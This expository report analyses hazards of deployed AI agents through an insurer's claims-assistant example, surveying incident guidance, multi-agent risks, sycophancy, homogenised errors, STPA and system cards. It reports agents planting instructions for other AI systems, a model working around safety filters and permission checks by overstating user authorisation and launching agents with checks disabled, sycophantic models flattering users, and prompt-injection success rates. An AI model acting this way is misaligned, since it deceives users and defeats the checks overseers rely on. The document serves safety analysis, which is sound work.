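The American agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded to incidents like these with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say that deployers may use them too.

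Most of the technical advice concerns permissions. An agent should have only the access its task needs, and its network access should go through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible. Its instructions should state the limits of the task, and its operator should be able to stop it quickly. AISI's July test had neither the list of destinations nor the written limits. The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. In July, Australia's signals and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), recommended that organisations also set explicit limits on what agents may plan and do on their own.

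The American guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit rules. An action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed, because an adversary directed it. Suppose the insurer pays £200 into a stranger's account. This could be a control incident if the model chose the account without instruction and against the insurer's rules, but not if a hostile email supplied the account number.

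Entry H-014, the unmatched payee account, also falls outside the definition. A customer mistypes an account number, and the assistant pays that account as instructed without breaking any rule, because no rule covers the mistake. The definition suits the agencies' purpose of dealing with agents that act against their operators' intentions. An insurer that used it to decide what to log would leave out H-014, even though one check on the payee could prevent the loss in all three cases.

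### Agents from different suppliers

An organisation that runs several agents can read all their logs and change any of the agents, but it cannot do either with other companies' agents. The claims assistant already reads mail from strangers, and some of that mail will come from customers' personal assistants or repair firms' billing agents, which have different models, instructions and owners.

Nugteren distinguishes three ways in which such agents can cause harm together. They may fail to coordinate despite having compatible goals, pursue conflicting goals, or cooperate against someone else's interests. All three can happen while every agent follows its own instructions.

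An instruction can change as agents pass it on. Suppose a customer asks her personal assistant whether her insurer would cover a repair to her freezer. The assistant asks a repair firm's agent for a quote and adds that the customer would like the work done if the insurance covers it. The repair agent then tells the insurer's claims assistant that the customer has approved a £180 repair, and the claims assistant pays. Each message is a plausible reading of the one before, but the customer never approved the repair. The claims assistant treated the repair agent's report of her approval as sufficient authority to pay.

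Field evidence shows that agents can influence one another through places nobody intended as a connection. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the accounts. The first agent also tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. Fortune (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site and used it as a message board. AISI ran all the agents in its test, and OpenAI ran all those on the wiki, so neither case directly demonstrates the risk from agents under separate control, though it is reasonable to infer that risk from them.

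Agents can also create feedback loops. Suppose the repair firm's agent quotes 5% more than the last price the insurer accepted, and the claims assistant accepts any quotation within 10% of the last one it paid. Although both rules seem cautious, together they raise the price by 5% per repair, so it more than doubles after 15 repairs. Each company would see only a series of small increases within its own limits. A fixed price ceiling would stop the increases, but someone would have to realise that it was needed.

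The best-known example of such a loop comes from the stock market. Nugteren recounts that in the Flash Crash of May 2010, a single sell order set off reactions among many trading programs and temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes, although no individual system had malfunctioned. The crash is good evidence that automated systems under separate control can destabilise one another, but weaker evidence about claims assistants, because trading programs react to prices far faster than companies exchange mail. The slower pace gives people more time to notice a loop, provided that someone is comparing prices across claims.

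Insurers and customers normally have conflicting goals, and agents make it easier for customers to persist. Few people would write 20 letters over £200 of food, but a customer's agent might resubmit a refused claim in 20 different wordings. If each wording had an independent 5% chance of getting a claim wrongly accepted, the chance of at least one success would be about 64%. The insurer can reduce the risk by making its software treat every resubmission as the same claim and send the second one to a person. So far, only argument supports this concern and the worry that agents from competing firms might learn to keep prices high.

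*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that testing each model alone can miss what two models make possible together. In the experiment, a person deliberately divides a harmful task between two models from different suppliers. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked alone. Nugteren reports these figures but attributes the difference solely to the models' interaction, which leaves out the person's role. The experiment does not measure how often two agents would cause harm with nobody directing them.

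The safest rule for the claims assistant is to treat anything another company's agent writes as a statement to verify. If a repair needs the customer's approval, the insurer should get it from the customer, through its own website or by telephone. Nugteren also recommends verifiable identifiers for agents and logs detailed enough to reconstruct their exchanges, but identifier technology is still at an early stage. NIST, NSA and CISA advise limiting communication between agents to intended channels, which works best within one organisation. It would not keep out messages from a customer's agent, because they reach the insurer through the claims mailbox, which is an intended channel.

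## Harms that show only across many users

Some hazards depend on how many people use a system, who they are and how long they use it. A tester may never come across these hazards, whereas an engineer can find an unmatched payee account or an overly broad permission by following one claim through the system. Most of the evidence comes from consumer chatbots, which have far more users than an insurer's claims assistant.

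### Rare events in large numbers

Suppose a model provider reads 10,000 test conversations and finds no harmful case. If every conversation has the same independent chance *p* of causing harm, the chance of finding none is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03%, so the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher. The rate may be much lower, but the test cannot rule out 0.03%.

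At that rate, 100 million conversations would contain 30,000 harmful cases. A deployer with 2,000 conversations would average 0.6 harmful cases and have about a 55% chance of seeing none. Among 100 such deployers, about 55 would see none, 33 would see one and 12 would see more than one. A deployer with a single case could easily mistake it for an ordinary complaint.

Testing more conversations lowers the bound slowly. To reach one in a million, the provider would need to test about three million conversations and find no harmful case. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs fewer tests. The researchers estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it usually doesn't. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, which let them forecast risks for up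 to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The accuracy of such a forecast still depends on how closely the test queries match what real users write.

### Users unlike the test users

Testers are often unlike the users most at risk. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in a state where a chatbot's replies do harm 20% of the time, and nobody else is harmed. The overall rate is 0.02%, low enough that a test of 10,000 conversations could miss it. Running more tests won't reveal the problem if none of the testers are in that state.

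In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the rates below. The last column applies them to 800 million weekly users, the approximate audience reported by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) in *Who's in Charge?*

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
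|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of such conversations, reviewed its definitions with outside mental health experts, and looked for matching signs in real traffic. One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. In the suicide row, the message column covers both explicit and implicit signs, while the user column covers only explicit ones. OpenAI warns that all the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

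False positives are a particular problem when events are this rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of users who show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 700 of whom show the signs, it would flag 693 correctly and 9,993 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges it has to accept some false positives but gives no error rates for its detector, so outsiders cannot correct its figures.

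OpenAI's later updates contain no new rates. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million weekly users. The newest large count comes from Sharma and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and two other institutions, who used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of the conversations, for example because the model had confirmed a delusion. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the researchers estimate 76,000 of the first kind and 300,000 of the second each day.

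These figures count conversations, not people, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. They are also approximate, because the classifier's ratings were within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a person might have called some of the "severe" cases moderate. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% for software development. A test set made up mostly of programming questions would therefore give a misleadingly low rate.

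None of these counts show that a chatbot caused anyone's crisis. People have psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts without chatbots, and someone already in distress may turn to one for help. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who used different systems or none. Sharma and colleagues came a little closer by looking for signs that users had adopted a false belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. This is probably an undercount, since many people would never report back, and it doesn't show what those users would have believed without the chatbot.

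Clinical evidence is still limited. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of AI psychosis cases at one large medical centre involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. This would suggest that such patients are especially vulnerable only if first episodes were less common among the centre's other patients with psychosis. The question of cause is also being litigated, in lawsuits that a Californian court has combined into one proceeding.

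An insurer has vulnerable customers too, because people make claims after fires, burglaries and deaths. When its staff write test letters about spoiled food, they probably wouldn't think to write one from a suicidal customer.

### Long use and memory

Average use is a poor guide to heavy use. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) also reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers use it for more than three hours without a break. Even 1% of a million teenagers would be 10,000 people, and their conversations would be much longer than a typical test.

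The scaffolding around many chatbots also stores notes from earlier conversations and adds them to the model's input, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the effect in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot, sending 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave five models descriptions of personal conflicts, with and without each student's history, and measured how often the advice found no fault with the person asking.

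A short profile drawn from the user's history made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more agreeable, Claude Sonnet 4 33% and GPT 4.1 Mini 16%. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the history was synthetic and had nothing to do with the user, so part of the effect may come from long input rather than knowledge of the user.

Two other tests found an effect in the same direction. *OP-Bench* (2026) found more deferential language with memory switched on, for users with very different backgrounds. *PersistBench* (2026) gave five models 200 questions designed to provoke sycophancy. Without memory, the models failed substantially less often, but still about 30% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because the language model that judged the answers was given the user's stored beliefs and may have counted chance agreement as flattery.

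Using a model repeatedly can also change how people deal with it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek advice from a model every day for five days. Several of the changes in how participants dealt with the model came from repeated exposure rather than personalisation, though personalisation did affect their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. Switching off memory would therefore not remove every effect of long use, and tests that use a new participant for each session would miss the effects of repeated exposure.

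Memory can also make a system safer, because a request that looks harmless may be alarming given what the same person wrote last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT uses only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. An insurer that deleted all history to prevent flattery would lose this protection.

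### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and by the next day it had reached all users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several adjustments, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

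The automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. A small trial suggested that users liked the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off but didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users had responded well.

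The trial could not easily have revealed the problem. If the update harms one user in 1,000, and each of them gives a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up, the approval rate falls by 0.1 percentage points. With approval normally around 90%, detecting that fall would take well over a million users in each group. Some of the harmed users may also have given a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

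OpenAI noticed the problem by monitoring early use and feedback over the weekend after the release. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests. It also admits it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

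### The same mistake at many deployers

A model used by many companies can repeat one mistake on the same people. Suppose ten insurers build claims assistants on one model, and it misreads the receipts of a particular shop. Each insurer wrongly refuses 1% of claims. A regular customer of that shop changes insurer after a refusal, expecting a 99% chance of fair treatment, and is wrongly refused again. Each insurer's error rate still looks acceptable because the errors are concentrated on the same customers and the overall rate hasn't risen.

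*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this outcome homogenisation and proposes that systems with shared components, such as training data, will produce more of it. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found a similar pattern in commercial models. When the most accurate model failed a user, the probability that all the others also failed them rose by 37%.

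*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real decisions, covers about 4 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by one supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used the results to recommend or reject them. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected by all ten. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, only about 0.02% would have been. However, these applicants may have chosen more selective positions than average.

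Shared models explain little of this, because few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers. Shared data is a likelier cause, since pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days. The rejected applicants were also suited to some jobs. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them.

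One weakness of the comparison with independent decisions is that a poor candidate may fail everywhere for good reasons. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications, where repeated rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. But that experiment's designers had made the applications equally appealing, which removes most of the differences in merit. Bommasani and colleagues' own study is strong evidence that rejections cluster, but it doesn't show how many were mistakes.

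Unlike the pymetrics models, the ten open models tested in *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) are language models. Each chose between pairs of invented applicants. All ten rejected the same applicant in 17.3% of cases, compared with 5.6% before they were trained to follow instructions. Some agreement is desirable, since ten perfect judges would all reject the weaker applicant in every pair. But the instruction-trained models were 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and the share of applicants rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

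A staff member looking at the receipt would give an insurer a more independent check on a refused claim than a different model would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Whether these are model faults

Flattery, bias and misread receipts may all be faults in a model that a large audience only makes more visible. This is true of the flattery in the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so the updated model breached a written requirement that OpenAI could have tested for. To check whether it is also true of bias and misread receipts, one can ask whether the harm changes when the model stays the same.

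| Harm | What it depends on | A change that leaves the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| More flattering advice after weeks of use | Memory, and partly the model | Leave the user's profile out of requests for advice |
| A parent gets no warning about a child's crisis | Interface | Make sure alerts work before the child can start a chat |
| A customer in crisis gets a routine automated letter | Audience | Send such mail to staff |
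| A 0.03% error harms 30,000 people | The model and scale | Add a check before the output takes effect |
| Several companies wrongly refuse the same person | Shared models or data | Have a person review refusals |

*PersistBench* compared the same models with and without memory, so the increase in flattery comes from combining model and memory, while the remaining 30% comes mostly from the models themselves. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, which suggests that better training can also remove some of the increase.

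The parental alerts are a clearer case. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes OpenAI's reply that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Even if OpenAI is right, a child could be in crisis during those first hours while the parent believes the alerts are on, and a better model would not remove that delay.

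Scale alone raises the risk without creating a new hazard, but correlated failure does create one. If the systems at every company fail in the same way and refuse the same person, that person has nowhere else to go. A single deployer cannot cause this alone.

For the claims assistant, the most important factor is who it writes to. An insurer could record the hazard that the assistant may keep sending automated replies to a customer whose letters show signs of crisis. If such letters made up 0.15% of the mail, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about three, too few to test how the assistant handles them, so the insurer would need a separate set of test letters written with clinicians' help.

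## Which party's analysis can see these hazards

The insurer can write test letters from customers in crisis because it knows who its customers are. The model provider lacks that knowledge, but it can compare conversations from thousands of companies, which no insurer can do. Four conditions determine which hazards a party is able to find:

- Scope: its analysis covers the assembled system and the people who use it.
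- Design: it knows how the parts fit together, including the permissions, instructions and checks.
- Testing: it can run the whole system, or a close copy, in realistic conditions.
- Feedback: it learns what happens when people use the system.

Some hazards can be found without all four. Scope and design are enough to find H-014 (the unmatched payee account), because an engineer who reads the payment service's documentation and the scaffolding's code can see that neither the service nor the scaffolding checks the payee. Finding the failure rate of 100-step claims takes testing, because the design doesn't show it. Harm to one user in 10,000 usually comes to light only through feedback.

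Many parties meet only some of the four conditions. The supplier of Ariane 5's inertial unit could test it rigorously, but the specification left out the rocket's trajectory. A party that meets all four can still miss a hazard. OpenAI built, ran and monitored the version of ChatGPT that became sycophantic in April 2025, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of looking for hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. Engineers use it mainly in fields such as aviation, where accidents can kill. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* applies part of it to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, one to list all events with their details, one to change an event, and one to send an email.

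In the example, the user adds a medical appointment for noon the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m. and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and accidentally reveals that the appointment is to treat a sexually transmitted disease. There is no attacker, and all three tools work correctly.

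*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) starts from possible losses, identifies which system behaviour could cause them, and sets safety requirements for the losses that matter enough to address. It doesn't map who controls what or go through the ways each action could go wrong. The paper defines all the steps of the method, and they apply to the calendar agent without much difficulty.

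Analysts begin by listing everyone the system affects, what each person values, and what losing it would mean. Disclosing the appointment is a loss for the user, who values privacy, and hearing too late is a loss for Bob, who values prompt notice. The hazard behind the first loss is that an email can include details of a private event in which its recipient has no part. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that every email must leave out such details.

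Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a map of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The user controls the agent through requests and confirmations, and the agent controls the calendar and outgoing mail through its tools. The developer chooses the agent's instructions and tools, and the model provider decides when the model changes. The map already shows two weaknesses. The calendar returns every event in full, whether or not the agent needs it, and the user approves the new time but not the wording of the email.

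The analysts then look for unsafe control actions. Hong and colleagues use a checklist of six ways in which an action can go wrong. For the action of emailing people about the moved meeting, it might produce these entries:

| How the action goes wrong | Result for the calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody tells Bob, who turns up at noon |
| Incorrect | The email gives the private appointment as the reason |
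| Mistimed | The email arrives after noon |
| In the wrong order | The email goes out first, and then the calendar change fails |
| Prolonged | The agent keeps proposing new times after Bob has agreed to one |
| Stopped early | The agent tells Bob but not the other participants |

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. The agent may mention the appointment because the full calendar is in the model's input, because nothing marks the title as private, or because its instructions encourage it to give reasons. Some scenarios begin much further from the unsafe action. In an example from Hong and colleagues, data scientists trust the improvements in a new model version and don't check how that version affects the system's use of outside services.

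Each scenario suggests a control. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* proposes software outside the model that intercepts every tool call and blocks it, allows it or asks the user. One rule keeps event details from anyone who isn't attending, and another requires an email to every attendee after each change. The researchers wrote a formal model of the system and had a program search every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length. The program quickly found a leak when the system had no rules, but found none when the rules were in place. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell the participants under those rules.

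This result holds for the formal model, which assumes that every piece of data carries a correct privacy label. The researchers had not yet built the software for a real agent. Their strictest suggestion, to block all email once the agent has listed the calendar, would prevent the agent from sending the notices that the other rule requires, because it has to read the calendar to find a clash.

### What a part-by-part analysis misses

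In an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst takes each part in turn and considers how it could fail and what would follow. For the calendar agent, the analyst might write that the calendar could return out-of-date events, the mail service could lose a message, and the model could invent a meeting. These failures are worth knowing about, but none of them describes the leak, in which the calendar was accurate, the email arrived, and its contents were true.

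*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fault trees and FMEA, which deal with broken components, from STPA, which deals with unsafe interactions among components that each work as designed. A good FMEA analyst could still have listed "the model puts private details in an email" as a failure, but only after someone had decided that the model must not do so. STPA starts from the loss, so the analyst has to write that requirement.

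The method also applies to the controls that analysts add. Hong and colleagues tried it on a chatbot that recommends walking trails and designed a dashboard to monitor the chatbot's performance. When they analysed the dashboard, they noticed that nothing ensured anyone would look at it regularly.

The main drawback is the amount of work. For the trail chatbot, Hong and colleagues used a language model to help list 20 groups of people, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. The analysis of losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2, but people still had to judge the results, and the researchers designed controls for only three of the 50 hazards. Some of the hazards, such as poor personalisation, are really missing features. The paper is a position paper with one example, and it doesn't compare STPA with what engineers would have found without it. It is therefore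 stronger evidence that STPA can be applied to an ordinary AI product than that STPA finds most of the hazards.

STPA also needs information from every party. To analyse the claims assistant, the insurer would need to know when the model version changes, what the payment service checks, what the customer database returns, which instructions the integrator wrote, and what staff do when the assistant passes them a claim. Some of this is hard to get. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* criticises the Model Context Protocol because its tool descriptions include only minimal, optional notes on how a tool behaves. The paper proposes compulsory labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. The labels would help only if suppliers filled them in honestly, so the paper suggests using trusted vendors or having somebody certify them.

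### The model provider's view under the EU code

The EU has the most detailed public rules on what a model provider should examine. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) describes a voluntary code, published in July 2025, that helps providers show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta refused, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, which CSET describes as those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

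The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies to models and not to AI systems. Under it, providers should still consider, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture and other software that the model may be built into. So the assembled system is partly within scope, as far as the provider can predict it.

Appendix 1.3 of the chapter lists possible sources of risk. They include:

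- unreliable performance
- access to tools
- the level of human oversight
- interactions with other AI systems
- the number of business users and end users

Most of the factors behind the claims assistant's hazards appear here. Indirect prompt injection is not named, although tool access and the removal of guardrails come close to covering it.

However, providers use this list to look for systemic risks, which are specific to the most capable models, have a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely. Under the chapter, every provider must assess four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider wider risks, including those to public mental health, privacy and non-discrimination. The chapter could therefore cover a chatbot that harms vulnerable people in large numbers, but it almost certainly does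 not cover one insurer's unmatched payee account, even if that hazard is foreseeable.

The passages on evaluation have a similar limit. Providers should test a model with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those they expect it to have, based on the uses they plan and on known uses of similar models. They must record their assumptions about how others will build the model into systems. They must also keep a detailed description of how it is actually built in, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". Samwald and colleagues encourage providers to cooperate with the companies that use their models and to agree on sharing information, but don't require a provider to find out what each insurer has connected.

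After release, a provider that runs its own products must monitor the model in them. Suggested methods for monitoring it in other companies' products include user feedback, incident forms, public forums and logs that protect privacy. The provider must also tell those companies how to report serious incidents, and must update its risk report if the model's tools or uses change materially. According to the chapter, information about an incident is often scattered and may be lost before the provider hears of it.

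An insurer would benefit from reading the provider's assumptions, but it may never see them. Providers give their full reports to the EU's AI Office. CSET points out that providers have to publish summaries only in limited circumstances, and the chapter lets them remove sensitive commercial information.

### System cards as hazard analysis

A provider's system card may differ from the report sent to the AI Office, so comparing the card with the code shows only what a customer can learn. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 meets several of the code's aims. It gives separate results for prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use, which is a form of testing with the expected tools. It also reports that safety instructions on the company's website improved the model's handling of harmful requests, a result that depends on the scaffolding as well as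 the model.

Monitoring inside Anthropic found that, in rare cases, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. The model did these things to finish the user's task, and they made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. At that rate, a claims assistant that produces 50 outputs per claim would have fewer than 50 such events in 10,000 claims. The rate might not apply, because the insurer's tasks and checks are different, but the finding is a good reason to test what the assistant does when a permission check breaks.

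The card covers an earlier version of the models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the card for the November versions also has a section on prompt injection in agents.

OpenAI publishes comparable tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, while instructions hidden in emails, files and other material succeeded 3.77% of the time. The article warns that these rates apply to OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in a real product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

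A system card is therefore a poor substitute for a hazard analysis of the claims assistant, even when its tests are excellent. The card groups test results by type of misuse, behaviour and ability. A hazard analysis would start with a customer's money going astray and work back through the payment service, which the provider has no information about. An insurer can still use the card as evidence when estimating the likelihood of a particular cause, such as the model following a hidden instruction.

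The provider can do much more about these hazards when it also builds the product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent together with its browser, terminal and connections to outside data, and OpenAI added safeguards for that combination. Most companies that build agents buy the model from someone else, so they can't examine or safeguard it this way.

### What integrators disclose

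*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, based on public information up to the end of 2025. The companies had four weeks to correct these facts, but only four sent substantive comments.

Capability results were easier to find than safety results. Nine of the 30 agents had published scores on capability benchmarks. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, and all four came from companies that also train the model. The companies disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and there was no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

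The gaps were largest for the products most similar to the claims assistant. For platforms on which businesses build their own agents, Staufer and colleagues found nothing public for 66% of the entries on safety, compared with 44% for chat products. Those companies may still test their products without publishing the details. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its platform for business agents but published neither the method nor the results. An insurer choosing a product would be no better informed than if the company had done no testing.

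HubSpot's platform also shows how the integrator's work can be split. HubSpot supplies templates and selects an OpenAI model, while the business using the platform fills in the templates and decides which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues conclude that neither can fully see what the other contributes, because HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and the business cannot inspect the model.

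Testing such an agent during design can give a misleading result. Across the business platforms, people direct the agent closely while they set it up, but afterwards an incoming email or a database change may start it with nobody watching. The kind of mistake that a person corrected during setup could then go uncorrected. For 12 of the 30 agents, the companies offered no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the customer reached a usage limit.

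### What deployers and tool suppliers can examine

Public evidence about what deployers test is thin, and none of the sources below shows what a typical insurer does before it turns an assistant on. The Index leaves out agents that a company uses only internally or for one specialised purpose, so it excludes most insurers' claims assistants. Hong and colleagues say that practitioners seldom look for hazards in advance when they build software with AI, but do not measure how often. EIOPA found in its survey that most insurers using generative AI were still at the proof-of-concept stage, so many had no finished system to test.

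As the deployer, the insurer could base tests on old claims with known outcomes, the recollections of staff who remember the strange ones, and bank records that show where the money went. No other party has all of these. But the insurer usually lacks access to the model's training and may lack the integrator's code, so it can often show that something goes wrong but not why.

Tool suppliers know what their own service does but may not know that an AI system is using it. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents had published stable details that let a website recognise them, while six identified themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that websites could verify the sender. A payment company knows more than a public website about who is using its service because its customers have accounts, but an account identifies the insurer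 without showing whether a clerk or a model chose the payee.

### The four kinds of hazard compared

The table assumes that four separate companies fill the four roles and that each looks carefully. The answer before the slash applies before release, and the answer after it applies once the system is in use. "Partly" means the party can see a cause or a symptom but could not establish on its own that the hazard exists. Hazards of authority have two rows because permissions inside one system are much easier to examine than agents in several companies.

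| Hazard | Model provider | Tool supplier | Integrator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Partly / partly | Partly / no | Yes / partly | Partly / partly |
| Accumulating errors | Partly / no | No / no | Partly / partly | Yes / yes |
| Permissions that combine | No / partly | Partly / partly | Yes / partly | Partly / yes |
| Agents from different companies | Partly / partly | No / partly | Partly / partly | Partly / partly |
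| Harms across many users | Partly / partly | No / no | Partly / partly | Partly / partly |

In every row, the integrator has a partial view of a system in use, because the deployer usually holds the records and may not share them.

Before release, the integrator is best placed to spot the hazard of hidden instructions, because it knows whether the assistant combines private data, mail from strangers and a way to send data out. The provider can measure how often attacks succeed, but the results vary so much between settings that the rate for an untested product is a guess. A tool supplier can see the hazard if its own tool combines all three, as GitHub's connector did. The deployer can send hostile test mail, though it may not know everything the product connects to. Once the product is in use, the tools receive valid requests, so their suppliers see nothing unusual. The provider may recognise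 an attack it has seen at other customers. The deployer holds the full record of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues considered such records too long for people to inspect effectively.

For accumulating errors, the deployer has the advantage because it can run whole claims and compare the results with the right answers. The provider tests the model's accuracy on single steps or standard tasks, but the same accuracy can produce very different failure rates in different workflows. The integrator knows the number of steps and the checks between them but needs the deployer's claims to test the workflow realistically. Once the system is running, the provider may see that the assistant finished a claim but not learn whether the payment was right. OpenAI could estimate success rates for its research agents because its own staff were the users. A tool supplier sees individual calls, so it can't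 tell a search for the wrong customer's policy from any other search.

The design shows which permissions can be combined. An integrator that lists them can work out that the assistant could split one large loss into several small claims. The deployer knows which limits the business intended, but not always how the software implements them. The tool supplier knows only what its own credentials allow. Before release, the provider does not know the insurer's limits. After release, it can look for patterns across its customers. Anthropic did this with nearly a million tool calls, but had to infer from the text whether a person was involved. The payment company might notice three payments to one account in an hour, and the insurer can see from its own books that all three were for the same power cut.

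When agents from different companies affect one another, nobody has the full design. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that researchers with access to two suppliers' models can test them as a pair. A provider, an integrator or an insurer could therefore test the claims assistant against a simulated repair agent, but none of them could be sure that the simulation resembled the real one. Once the agents are in use, each company has only its own half of the exchange. A website that both agents visit may record both halves if it can recognise them as agents.

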